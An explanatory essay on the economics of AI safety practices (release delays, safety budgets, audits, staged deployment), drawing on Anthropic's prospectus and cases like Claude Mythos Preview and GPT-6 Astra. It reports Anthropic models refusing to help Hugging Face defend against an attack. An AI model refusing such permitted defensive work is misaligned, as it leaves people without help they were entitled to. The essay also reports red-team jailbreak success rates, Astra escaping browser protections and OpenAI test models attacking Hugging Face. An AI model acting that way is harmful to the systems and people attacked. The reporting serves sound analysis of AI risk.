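# Do slower releases, larger safety budgets and external audits pay off for AI developers?

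## The claim and the three practices behind it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. They repeatedly have to decide whether to release a model that is ready to sell or give their safety staff the extra time they want with it. Waiting loses sales now, and the company has to pay its suppliers of computing power either way. Defenders of caution argue that the company recovers this money later, because a careful developer can keep building and selling advanced AI for longer. If they are right, slower releases, larger safety budgets and outside audits are investments that even a company that cared only about profit would make.

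In February 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to decide whether to delay a release for more safety testing. According to a profile in Bloomberg Businessweek, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release when senior safety staff warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that without the right safeguards people could use it to help make bioweapons. Rivals were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. The testers offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours, but Amodei told them they would do a bad job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late. Amodei called the delay "painful", given the competition.

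During the extra days, Anthropic learned that it could have released on time. The days were not wasted, but the case shows how hard it is to measure the benefit of a delay. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a longer delay, with pretraining of Anthropic's next model put off by at least six weeks, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, long before there is a product to sell, so the cost of delaying it comes months later, when the product is released.

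### The three practices, and capacity

Staged deployment means releasing a model first to a few users, or with some of its abilities withheld, and widening access as evidence accumulates. In April 2026, Anthropic had finished a model that it considered too powerful for general release. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called this an unusual stance for a company reportedly preparing to go public, but one that could pay off.

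A safety budget is the money, staff and computing power that a developer assigns to preventing harm from its models rather than making them more capable or selling them. These uses compete directly because safety researchers and the people who build the next model want the same chips and often have the same skills. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic told investors in the draft prospectus for its share sale that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

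In an external audit, people whom a developer does not employ examine its models, practices or claims against a stated standard. Charities similarly hire outside accountants to check their books so that donors need not take the treasurer's word. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for more intrusive oversight by embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have access like an employee's and continuously check safety practice from inside the company. He pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine its models and safety practices.

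This spending is supposed to build capacity, meaning a developer's lasting ability to build and deploy advanced models safely. Capacity consists of knowledge, trained staff, monitoring systems, and the trust of customers and regulators. The idea is that a developer gives up some income now to gain capacity later, much as a farmer leaves a field fallow to improve the soil. But capacity is easier to lose than good soil, because trained staff can leave for a rival and trust can disappear quickly.

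### How a frontier developer earns and spends

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, which published its prospectus in October 2026 ahead of its listing. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June and then postponed it (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

Computing power is an AI developer's largest cost. Training a model uses a great deal of it before the model earns anything, and training may fail. Anthropic warned investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Every answer the finished model gives customers also uses computing power. In 2025 Anthropic earned nearly $4.6 billion and had operating expenses of $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion paid for computing to train and run its models, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic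 warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

*What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, in The Indian Express, reports revenue of $16.3 billion and computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Those costs were 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. The operating loss, the amount by which operating costs exceeded revenue, was $693 million. The net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor measure of how the business performed, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge that grew as investors valued the company more highly.

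About 80% of the revenue in these accounts came from customers who pay according to how much they use Claude, so income depends on people choosing the model again every day. New releases increase that use, and Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to remain competitive. When a release is delayed, the developer can still sell its older models, but it loses the additional revenue the new model would have brought, along with any customers who move to a rival in the meantime.

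Anthropic also books much of its computing years ahead. At the end of September 2026 it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It must pay Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, and The Indian Express explains that using less capacity would mostly not reduce those sums. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that a further deal with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of the rocket company SpaceX, costs about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $5.7 billion a month. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027, though, so some of these "fixed" obligations are much firmer than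 others.

In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in February, Amodei explained why he did not buy even more computing. If a developer orders $10 trillion of computing for mid-2027 and the very capable AI that would pay for it arrives in mid-2028, he said, "You go bankrupt." The order was hypothetical, but a delay postpones revenue without postponing the bills for an order of any size, even when the developer chooses the delay.

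Anthropic, however, has large cash reserves. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Rushing a release can also cost money. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*).

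### Private and social return

Much of a safety measure's benefit never appears in the accounts of the developer that paid for it. The private return is the part of the benefit that reaches that developer. The social return is the whole benefit, including what goes to rivals, users and the public. A measure can therefore benefit the world overall even if it leaves the developer worse off.

Anthropic's prospectus contains an unusually clear example. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic goes on earning from these customers while it investigates them, so catching them sooner would mean less money. Where the customer was preparing a cyberattack, say, most of the benefit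 of an early block would go to the intended victims, who pay Anthropic nothing. (The estimate also includes breaches of commercial terms, which may endanger nobody.)

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the general argument before any of this revenue existed. They argue that companies have financial reasons to make their products safe, because buyers who know that a product is dangerous will refuse it or pay less, accidents damage a company's reputation, and lawsuits and new regulation cost money. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years should therefore consider these effects in its decisions. But they also expect responsible development to cost more than the testing and research, because it means declining to build some products, limiting how well others perform, and perhaps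 giving up the advantage of being first to market. They warn that this cost "may not be recouped" through higher sales or avoided litigation.

Their reason is partly that buyers of a complex model cannot easily tell how safe it is, and so cannot pay more for a safer one, and partly that harm spreads beyond buyers. Their example is a Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. When a failure harms outsiders and no court or regulator makes the manufacturer pay for that harm, the manufacturer will spend less on preventing it than society would want.

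Benefits also spread to rivals, and one prominent strategy depends on this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt Anthropic's published safety methods and match its practices to compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in it. Anthropic alone gains the recruit, but once rivals copy the practice, the public is better off and Anthropic's edge in hiring shrinks. This spread weakens a profit-minded company's reason to go first, although it also puts some of the cost on rivals.

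A safety practice can also be profitable for the developer but nearly useless to everyone else. For example, an audit that finds nothing and changes nothing might still reassure customers and win contracts.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that caution is an investment consists of several linked claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

1. The near-term cost is bounded. A developer that waits must be able to say roughly how much it stands to lose, and must be able to survive losing it. Company accounts bear on this, as do the cancellation terms in computing contracts and sales figures from before and after a late release. A delay with no end date would break the premise, and so would one that handed a market to a rival for good.

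2. The spending builds something that lasts. A test of one model is worth less once a newer model has replaced it, while a monitoring system or a trained team may serve for years. The evidence here is mostly technical: records of incidents, research that others can reproduce, and whether the same checks go faster on the next model. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Anthropic nonetheless told investors that the returns on its safety investments are unclear.

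3. The developer collects enough of the benefit. This is the question of private return, and the answer lies in what customers, insurers, courts and regulators actually do. Peter Zaffino, the chief executive of the insurer AIG, told Bloomberg Businessweek that he picked Anthropic for its focus on trustworthiness and on citing specific data sources accurately. That is one customer's account of his own motives, and reliable citations are not the same thing as protection against catastrophe. Prices and contracts that differ between careful and careless developers would say more.

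4. The developer stays competitive long enough to collect it. Market shares and gaps in capability between companies are relevant, and so is the record of how rivals have responded when one developer held back. Economists also study the question with mathematical models of races. Much depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage and say openly that there may be none, since a company that arrives later can learn from the leader's research and face clearer regulation. In that case waiting costs less.

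5. The developer's managers and owners decide on the long horizon. A delay can be profitable over ten years and still never happen if the people in charge answer for the next quarter. Voting rights, pay, company charters and the behaviour of boards under pressure are the evidence, and Anthropic's listing in November 2026 has given outsiders a good deal more of it to examine.

All five have to hold before a purely profit-seeking company would choose to wait, and the later gain must also be large enough and come soon enough to make up for the loss. If one fails, the practice may still be worth having. For instance, if the benefit goes mostly to other people, the argument becomes one for a common rule, meaning a limit or duty that binds every competing developer at once, instead of voluntary restraint.

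A company may also pay for safety simply because its people want to. Askell and colleagues think this is common, and treat developers as pure profit-seekers only to study the worst case. So when Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue" for the sake of its mission, he is describing a willingness to pay, not whether the company ever got the money back.

### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

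Amodei is the claim's most prominent advocate. He says he wants to show that a developer can build carefully and succeed commercially, and to make AI companies compete on safety. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes Anthropic as having centred its brand on safety and transparency. But on a podcast in February 2026 he spoke of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and, as Fortune (2026) reported, said that Anthropic's safety work makes that pressure even harder to handle.

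The doubters mostly expect pressure from competitors or investors to outweigh safety. The writer Matthew Yglesias, whom Amodei has consulted on his essays, credits Anthropic with good faith but told Bloomberg Businessweek that "if you're racing, it's hard to be safe." Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within two weeks both companies had published warnings about the speed of AI progress, released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that safety decisions which hurt profits will move the share price and give investors reason to press the company. In thezvi's reading, the prospectus played down how much Anthropic would really give up for safety, and he predicted that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. He wrote this before the November delay, which Anthropic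 began without waiting for its rivals.

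## When giving up profit now counts as an investment

A delay is an investment if the developer expects to gain more from it later than it loses now. The gain can be a lower chance of a serious incident, added capacity, or both. The delay pays when

C < Δp × L ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ + G

C is the profit that the developer gives up by waiting. Δp is the fall in the probability of a serious incident, and L is what that incident would cost the developer itself. t is the number of years until the incident would happen, and r is the yearly return that the developer's investors require. G is the present value of any lasting gain in capacity.

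Economists call the division by (1 + r)ᵗ discounting. A dollar that arrives later is worth less than a dollar today because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime. At 10% a year, $1.10 due in a year is worth $1 now. A decision's net present value is the sum of its discounted future gains and losses, minus what the company has to pay today. The rule above is equivalent to requiring that the delay's net present value be positive.

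### A worked example

As an example with invented figures, suppose a delay costs a developer $3 billion in lost profit and a serious incident would cost it $60 billion. Ignoring discounting and lasting gains for now, the delay breaks even if it cuts the probability of the incident by 5 percentage points, say from 10% to 5%, because 5% of $60 billion is $3 billion.

Now suppose the incident would cost society $200 billion in total, including the developer's $60 billion. The same delay then breaks even for society if it cuts the probability of an incident by 1.5 percentage points. A delay that cuts it by 3 points is therefore well worth it for society but still loses the developer money, because no court or customer makes the developer pay the other $140 billion.

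The starting probability also matters, because a delay cannot remove more risk than there was. If the chance of the incident was only 4%, even a delay that eliminated it would fall short of the 5-percentage-point reduction the developer needs.

The further away the incident is, the more a delay has to reduce its probability to be worth the lost profit. If the incident is three years away and investors require a return of 30% a year, the $60 billion loss is worth about $27 billion today, and the delay has to cut the probability by about 11 percentage points. If investors required only 10%, the delay would have to cut it by just under 7 points.

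The delay may cost more than the $3 billion, because some customers who move to a rival may never return. If the developer permanently loses 2% of a $40 billion annual profit, it loses $800 million every year. At a 10% discount rate, those losses are worth $8 billion today, which brings the full cost of the delay to $11 billion. Even without discounting the cost of the incident, the break-even threshold rises from 5 percentage points to about 18. The permanent loss is larger than the upfront cost, so whether the delay pays off depends heavily on how rivals respond.

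If the incident is also three years away and the required return is 10% throughout, the bar is about 24 points. If investors required 30%, it would be lower, at about 21. Impatient investors care less about a distant incident, but they also care less about customers lost in distant years.

A delay is easier to justify financially if it produces lasting gains. If the developer's staff use the time to build monitoring tools worth $1 billion on later models, the original threshold of 5 points drops to 3.3. Tools worth $3 billion would pay for the delay even if the model had been safe all along.

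Nobody can measure Δp for a real model, so a developer can't use the rule to decide whether to wait. The rule is more useful for working out what someone has to believe to justify a delay. An executive who defends a delay on grounds of profit alone, and expects to lose customers permanently, has to believe that the model was quite likely to cause a disaster.

### The value of waiting

The example assumes that the effect of the delay is known. In practice, a developer often waits because it hopes to find out whether the model is dangerous. Economists worked out the value of this kind of waiting for companies deciding whether to build factories.

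A positive net present value is not enough reason to invest when a company cannot undo the decision but could make it later, although business students are taught that it is. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains why, using the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal chances, and stay there.

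At a discount rate of 10%, building the factory now has a net present value of $300, but a company that waits a year and builds only if the price rises can expect $386. The extra $86 is the option value of waiting, which comes from not owning a factory if the price falls.

This value disappears if the company has to build now or never. Waiting also means missing a year of sales. Pindyck calculates that if the factory cost less than $642, the missed sales would outweigh the value of waiting, and the company should build at once. He adds that a company may have to move quickly to keep competitors out.

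Option values can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1986) found in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, under reasonable assumptions, a company should wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs. Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) develops the theory, in which companies wait to get better, though never complete, information. Few companies seem to calculate option values. In an older survey reported by the magazine CFO, 96% of respondents used net present value and only 11.4% used the option method.

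An AI developer can't easily undo a release. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model, but it can't undo an attack that someone has carried out using it. It also can't take back the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, once a thief has copied them.

In the invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that would lead to the $60 billion incident. The $3 billion delay gives staff time to run tests that catch half of such flaws. The tests then cut the probability of the incident by the 5 points needed, but only if the developer repairs or withholds a model that fails them.

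Even when the delay is a sound decision, the tests will find nothing 95% of the time. The developer will then have paid $3 billion to learn that it could have released on schedule. Anthropic had a similar experience on a smaller scale with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Whether such a delay was a sound decision depends on what the developer knew beforehand.

It also matters whether the length of the delay depends on what the staff find. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei would extend the current six-week delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. If he means it, the staff's findings can still lengthen the delay.

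Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so it is best for the industries where the technology could do the least damage to adopt it first and for the others to follow as confidence grows.

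In their example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher. The better technology should be adopted more slowly because it also does more damage when people misuse it, and its long-run benefits are so large that a short wait hardly reduces them.

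Private firms in the model adopt too early because they count only part of the damage, like the developer that counts $60 billion out of $200 billion. The result therefore gives society a much stronger reason to wait than it gives a single profit-seeking firm. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress that the numbers in such a calculation are hugely uncertain.

Their model makes a simplifying assumption that is especially important for AI developers, that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn more from early use, in which case some experimentation could be worthwhile.

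Their figures also imply that waiting alone reveals very little about the risk. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Ten years without one would therefore lower the estimated chance of disaster from 20% to about 13%, and six weeks would lower it only to 19.9%. A delay as short as Anthropic's has almost no option value unless staff use it to run tests they could not otherwise have run.

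Some flaws show up only when real people use the model, so testing inside the company won't reveal them. A small trial is then better than a longer wait. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a policy along these lines, in which the first choice is between immediate release and a restricted trial, and the trial's results then decide whether the model is released to the public or withdrawn. If a mistake would be easy to reverse, there is little reason to wait, because the developer can release the model, watch what happens and correct it.

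### The capability trap

Lasting gains in capacity can make a delay worthwhile, but companies are often bad at making this kind of investment even when it would clearly pay. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) looked for the reason in more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, and called what they found the capability trap.

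When a team is missing its target, the manager can get more output straight away by asking people to work harder. The manager can also spend time on maintenance, training and better methods, which take longer to raise output but keep it higher. Under pressure, people first work longer hours. When they have no more hours to give, they skip maintenance and training and spend that time on production.

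Output goes up at once. Machines usually keep running for a while after a missed service, so at first the extra production seems to have no downside. Then breakdowns and defects become more common and output falls below the target again. The manager applies more pressure, which leaves the staff even less time for maintenance, and the process deteriorates further.

Managers tend to mistake cuts to training and maintenance for extra effort. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a team that needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. When the manager applies pressure, the workers find two hours by cutting their breaks and four by cutting training and maintenance. The manager sees only that output has risen and concludes that people had been slacking, though only a third of the gain came from extra effort. When breakdowns increase months later, the manager is unlikely to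 connect them with the earlier pressure and will probably blame the workers again.

Getting out of the trap makes results worse before they improve. A factory has to keep repairing breakdowns while also taking working machines out of service for maintenance, so costs rise and output drops. Many managers then decide the new method has failed and give it up.

The chemicals company Du Pont was in this position in 1991. An internal study showed that it was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants had 10% to 15% less uptime. A team built a simulation game in which players ran a plant and could see the results of years of neglect or recovery within a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that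 had not. The plants were not randomly assigned to the programme, so better or keener managers may explain some of the difference.

BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the managers had seen this happen in the game and carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. Repenning and Sterman report that the programme created $43 million of value a year at a yearly cost of $320,000, though these figures come largely from company insiders. While the programme was under way, BP decided to sell the refinery. It found no buyer at a price it liked and announced that it would close the plant, but Clark USA bought it in 1998 for $215 million. Clark would therefore get the later savings from a programme BP had paid for, and BP recouped only as much of their value as the sale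 price reflected.

A closer match for AI development is a pair of programmes at an American carmaker, which Repenning and Sterman compared in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002). The same executive led both programmes in one division. The first, meant to speed up manufacturing, cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one. The second was meant to improve how engineers designed new products. Engineers were asked to document their work for colleagues to reuse and to learn new software, but they still had to meet their old deadlines.

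The design programme missed most of its goals. Engineers said they liked the new process but had no time to follow it, and one explained, "The only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product launch." Their managers blamed a lack of discipline. People in the factory could see within months whether a change had worked, but new products took years to develop, so the programme's leader had little to show for the money. He imagined a general manager telling the company's president that the division had missed its profit target because of a design process that wouldn't be fully in use for five years.

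AI developers also have launch dates. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. This should slow work on new models at first and may make later ones easier to secure, which is the worse-before-better pattern. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These look like a backlog of deferred maintenance, although Amodei said AI tools were finding similar numbers across the industry, so better detection explains some of the total.

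The comparison with the Lima refinery works better for security and monitoring than for preventing catastrophes. The refinery had more than 640 pump failures in 1991, so its managers could tell whether they were making progress by counting failures. Serious AI incidents may be so rare that careless and careful developers alike go years without one.

A factory that neglects its machines ends up producing less. But an AI developer that neglects safety research might keep releasing models and gaining customers, with no drop in sales to reveal the neglect. In that case, it isn't in a low-output trap, and catching up on safety won't bring the increase in sales that would pay for the work.

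Factories also know more about how to fix their problems. One team at Lima spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop a waste of butane that had been costing $1.5 million a year, and its members had known the solution for eight years. AI researchers do not yet know how to make a very capable model reliably safe, so the return on giving them extra time depends partly on whether their research succeeds. What they learn may also not last. Repenning and Sterman point out that improvements wear out faster in organisations where products and people change quickly, and both change very quickly at AI companies.

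A conference paper, *The Capability Trap*, suggests that the same pattern lay behind the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minnesota. A bridge is a better comparison than a pump for the worst AI risks because it can carry traffic normally through years of neglect and then suddenly fail.

### Insurance, legal duties and publicity

Developers also spend money on safety for reasons that the break-even rule does not capture, such as avoiding a loss that would ruin them. People who buy insurance expect to lose a little money on average, because the insurer has costs to cover, but they buy it because they could not afford the worst case. In the invented example, a 5% chance of losing $60 billion costs $3 billion on average. A developer with only $40 billion in the bank might sensibly pay $4 billion to remove that risk.

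By the same reasoning, a developer might choose a delay that fails the break-even test. The test counts only average results, and a company that goes bankrupt can't make up the loss later. Unlike insurance, which only pays out after an incident, such a delay makes the incident less likely. But if the developer uses the delay only to test one model, it has to pay again for the next one, like a policyholder renewing every year. Only work that carries over to later models adds to the developer's capacity.

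Once the law requires a measure, a developer has to compare its cost with the penalty for refusing, which may be losing the right to sell the model at all. Mathur reports that Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before developers train new frontier models or use them internally, along with independent testing and audits. If a legislature agreed, some of what Anthropic now spends by choice would become mandatory, and any competitor under the same law would have to pay for the same measures. Acting early could still pay off if Anthropic learned to do the work more cheaply than companies that started later.

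Publicity is the hardest motive to separate from investment, because a good reputation is part of capacity. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies. The one-day rise doesn't show whether investors thought the safety work would pay off, thought the good press would, or hoped that the whole industry would slow down and spend less, as Amodei urged in the same essay.

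The delay would have been useful to Anthropic even if nobody had heard about it. The company would still have 18,000 fewer security holes, more people working on safety, and restricted computing clusters that make its most sensitive models harder to steal. The evidence for these benefits so far is Amodei's own account.

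## Slower rollouts: what staged deployment buys and what it misses

A developer with doubts about a finished model can give people access gradually and watch what happens, instead of selling it to everyone at once or keeping it in the lab.

Staged deployment usually starts with only the company's own staff using the model. Selected outside testers come next. The developer may then release it publicly with restricted features, for example by training it to refuse to help with hacking. After a general release, any customer can use the full model. Companies skip stages or run two at once. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but let only a small group use its full hacking abilities.

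Delaying training is a separate decision from staging a deployment. When Anthropic put off pretraining in November 2026, it had no new model for anyone to try, whereas a developer that stages a deployment already has the model and is deciding who may use it. Published safety policies treat the two separately. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 developers' policies and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had only the deployment conditions, and Magic and NVIDIA had only the development ones. A developer can also withhold a model permanently and give up its sales instead of postponing them.

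Staging looks attractive under the break-even rule. It gives up less profit (C) than a complete delay because early users can pay. It may also produce a larger fall in risk (Δp) because outsiders find flaws that staff miss. How much larger depends on how many people use the model at each stage and who they are.

### What a clean trial can prove

Internal use is the best time to find out what a model can do, because staff can put dangerous requests to it in private and repeat a test thousands of times. In expert tests before Astra's release, OpenAI learned that the model could break out of a web browser's protections and run commands on the computer itself. When outside testers use a model for real work, the developer learns where it is unreliable and which legitimate requests it refuses. Once the public has access, even with some features restricted, people start trying to get around the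 safeguards. Very rare failures may not appear until after a general release, when there are enough users to expose them.

Suppose testers use a model in 10,000 separate sessions and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.03%. A higher rate would make a run with no failures even less likely, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.03%. In general, after n sessions without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

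A rate of 0.03% would still mean 30,000 failures in 100 million sessions. The true number might be zero, but the trial cannot show that. To lower the upper limit to 30 failures in 100 million sessions, the developer would need a much larger trial, with 10 million sessions and no failures.

Thirty thousand failures may be tolerable if they are wrong answers about train times, but not if they include one successful attack on a power grid. Small trials therefore catch common faults well but are poor at ruling out the rare disasters that would justify an expensive delay.

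The rule also assumes that the trial is a fair sample of later use and that somebody notices each failure. Deliberate misuse breaks the first assumption. Suppose one user in a million wants to carry out a cyberattack. A trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users has only a 1% chance of including one, while a service with 100 million users would have about 100. Developers also choose banks and security companies as testers instead of random users. These testers are unlikely to attack anyone, so a trial without failures is almost no evidence about what criminals would do.

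Developers therefore also ask people to play the attacker, which is called red-teaming. Red-teamers find weaknesses that ordinary users would never find by chance, but their results are hard to convert into a probability of harm. In one set of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including software that screens conversations and tighter limits on suspicious accounts. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and can reuse it until OpenAI notices.

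### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English prose. The company feared that people would use it for spam and fake news, so in February it published only a small version. It released three larger ones over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own copy of the full model.

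GPT-2 was free, so delaying its release cost OpenAI no sales. Once the weights were public, though, OpenAI could not monitor how people used them or cut off access, whereas the leading developers of 2026 mostly can do both.

Anthropic had much more money at stake with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too powerful for general release in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which it would charge $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

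Anthropic staged the release of Mythos Preview's abilities, though it had no plans to make the model itself generally available. It wanted to sell equally capable models to everyone once it had better safeguards, which it planned to try first on a less dangerous model.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also learned how reliable the model's assessments were. Security experts, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious in open-source software. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

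Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the open-source software, who had fixed only 75. Some asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic expected many more repairs within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, but admitted it was adding to an overloaded system.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic answers that publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. That is true, but withholding the details leaves outsiders unable to check most of its numbers. Users have provided some evidence. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and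 fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the model may not explain the whole increase.

The defenders' head start was also limited. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project and predicted that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The head start is useful only if defenders finish their repairs in that time.

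The free use cost Anthropic little, since even at full price the $100 million was about 0.6% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The sales it lost by restricting access to Mythos Preview are harder to estimate. Its revenue was higher in the third quarter than in the whole first half, but it was also releasing other models, and revenue might have grown even faster if Mythos Preview had been on general sale.

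Anthropic later found a less restrictive way to be careful. It sells the public Claude Fable, the same underlying model as Mythos with safeguards that block or limit dangerous uses. Vetted organisations can still get Mythos itself. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that access to Mythos was still restricted in late November, more than seven months after the first announcement. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so scientists lose very little to the safeguards on that test, though a security researcher would lose much more.

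Anthropic also now has a vetting programme, with three levels of access for security professionals, that it can reuse for later models. But restricted sales are not a dependable source of income. Mythos 5, an intermediate version, became unavailable to its customers for a time, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations only after the US government lifted export controls.

### Astra's restricted hacking abilities

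OpenAI at first objected to this kind of selectivity. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI introduced a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Its researcher Fouad Matin said that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). He had a point, since the AI developer chooses which bank gets early access, and that bank can repair its systems before its competitors can. Yet OpenAI also first released its model to a limited group of vetted users and planned to widen access over time.

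By September OpenAI was picking a much smaller group. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for such a model even during development.

The group with full access included the US government and other organisations responsible for critical infrastructure. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI wanted to see how the model performed for them before giving more security professionals access through a programme called Daybreak Blue, but it set no date for that expansion. The whole release was already some weeks late.

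These limits affected cybersecurity sales, which Forlini says OpenAI sees as a critical revenue stream. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and such interruptions can send customers elsewhere. In July, for example, OpenAI's own test models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but they refused to help, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead.

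OpenAI's sales still surged after GPT-6 came out in September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Holding back one set of abilities evidently didn't put most customers off. Doing so is much cheaper than holding back a whole model, provided the safeguards work.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to undo

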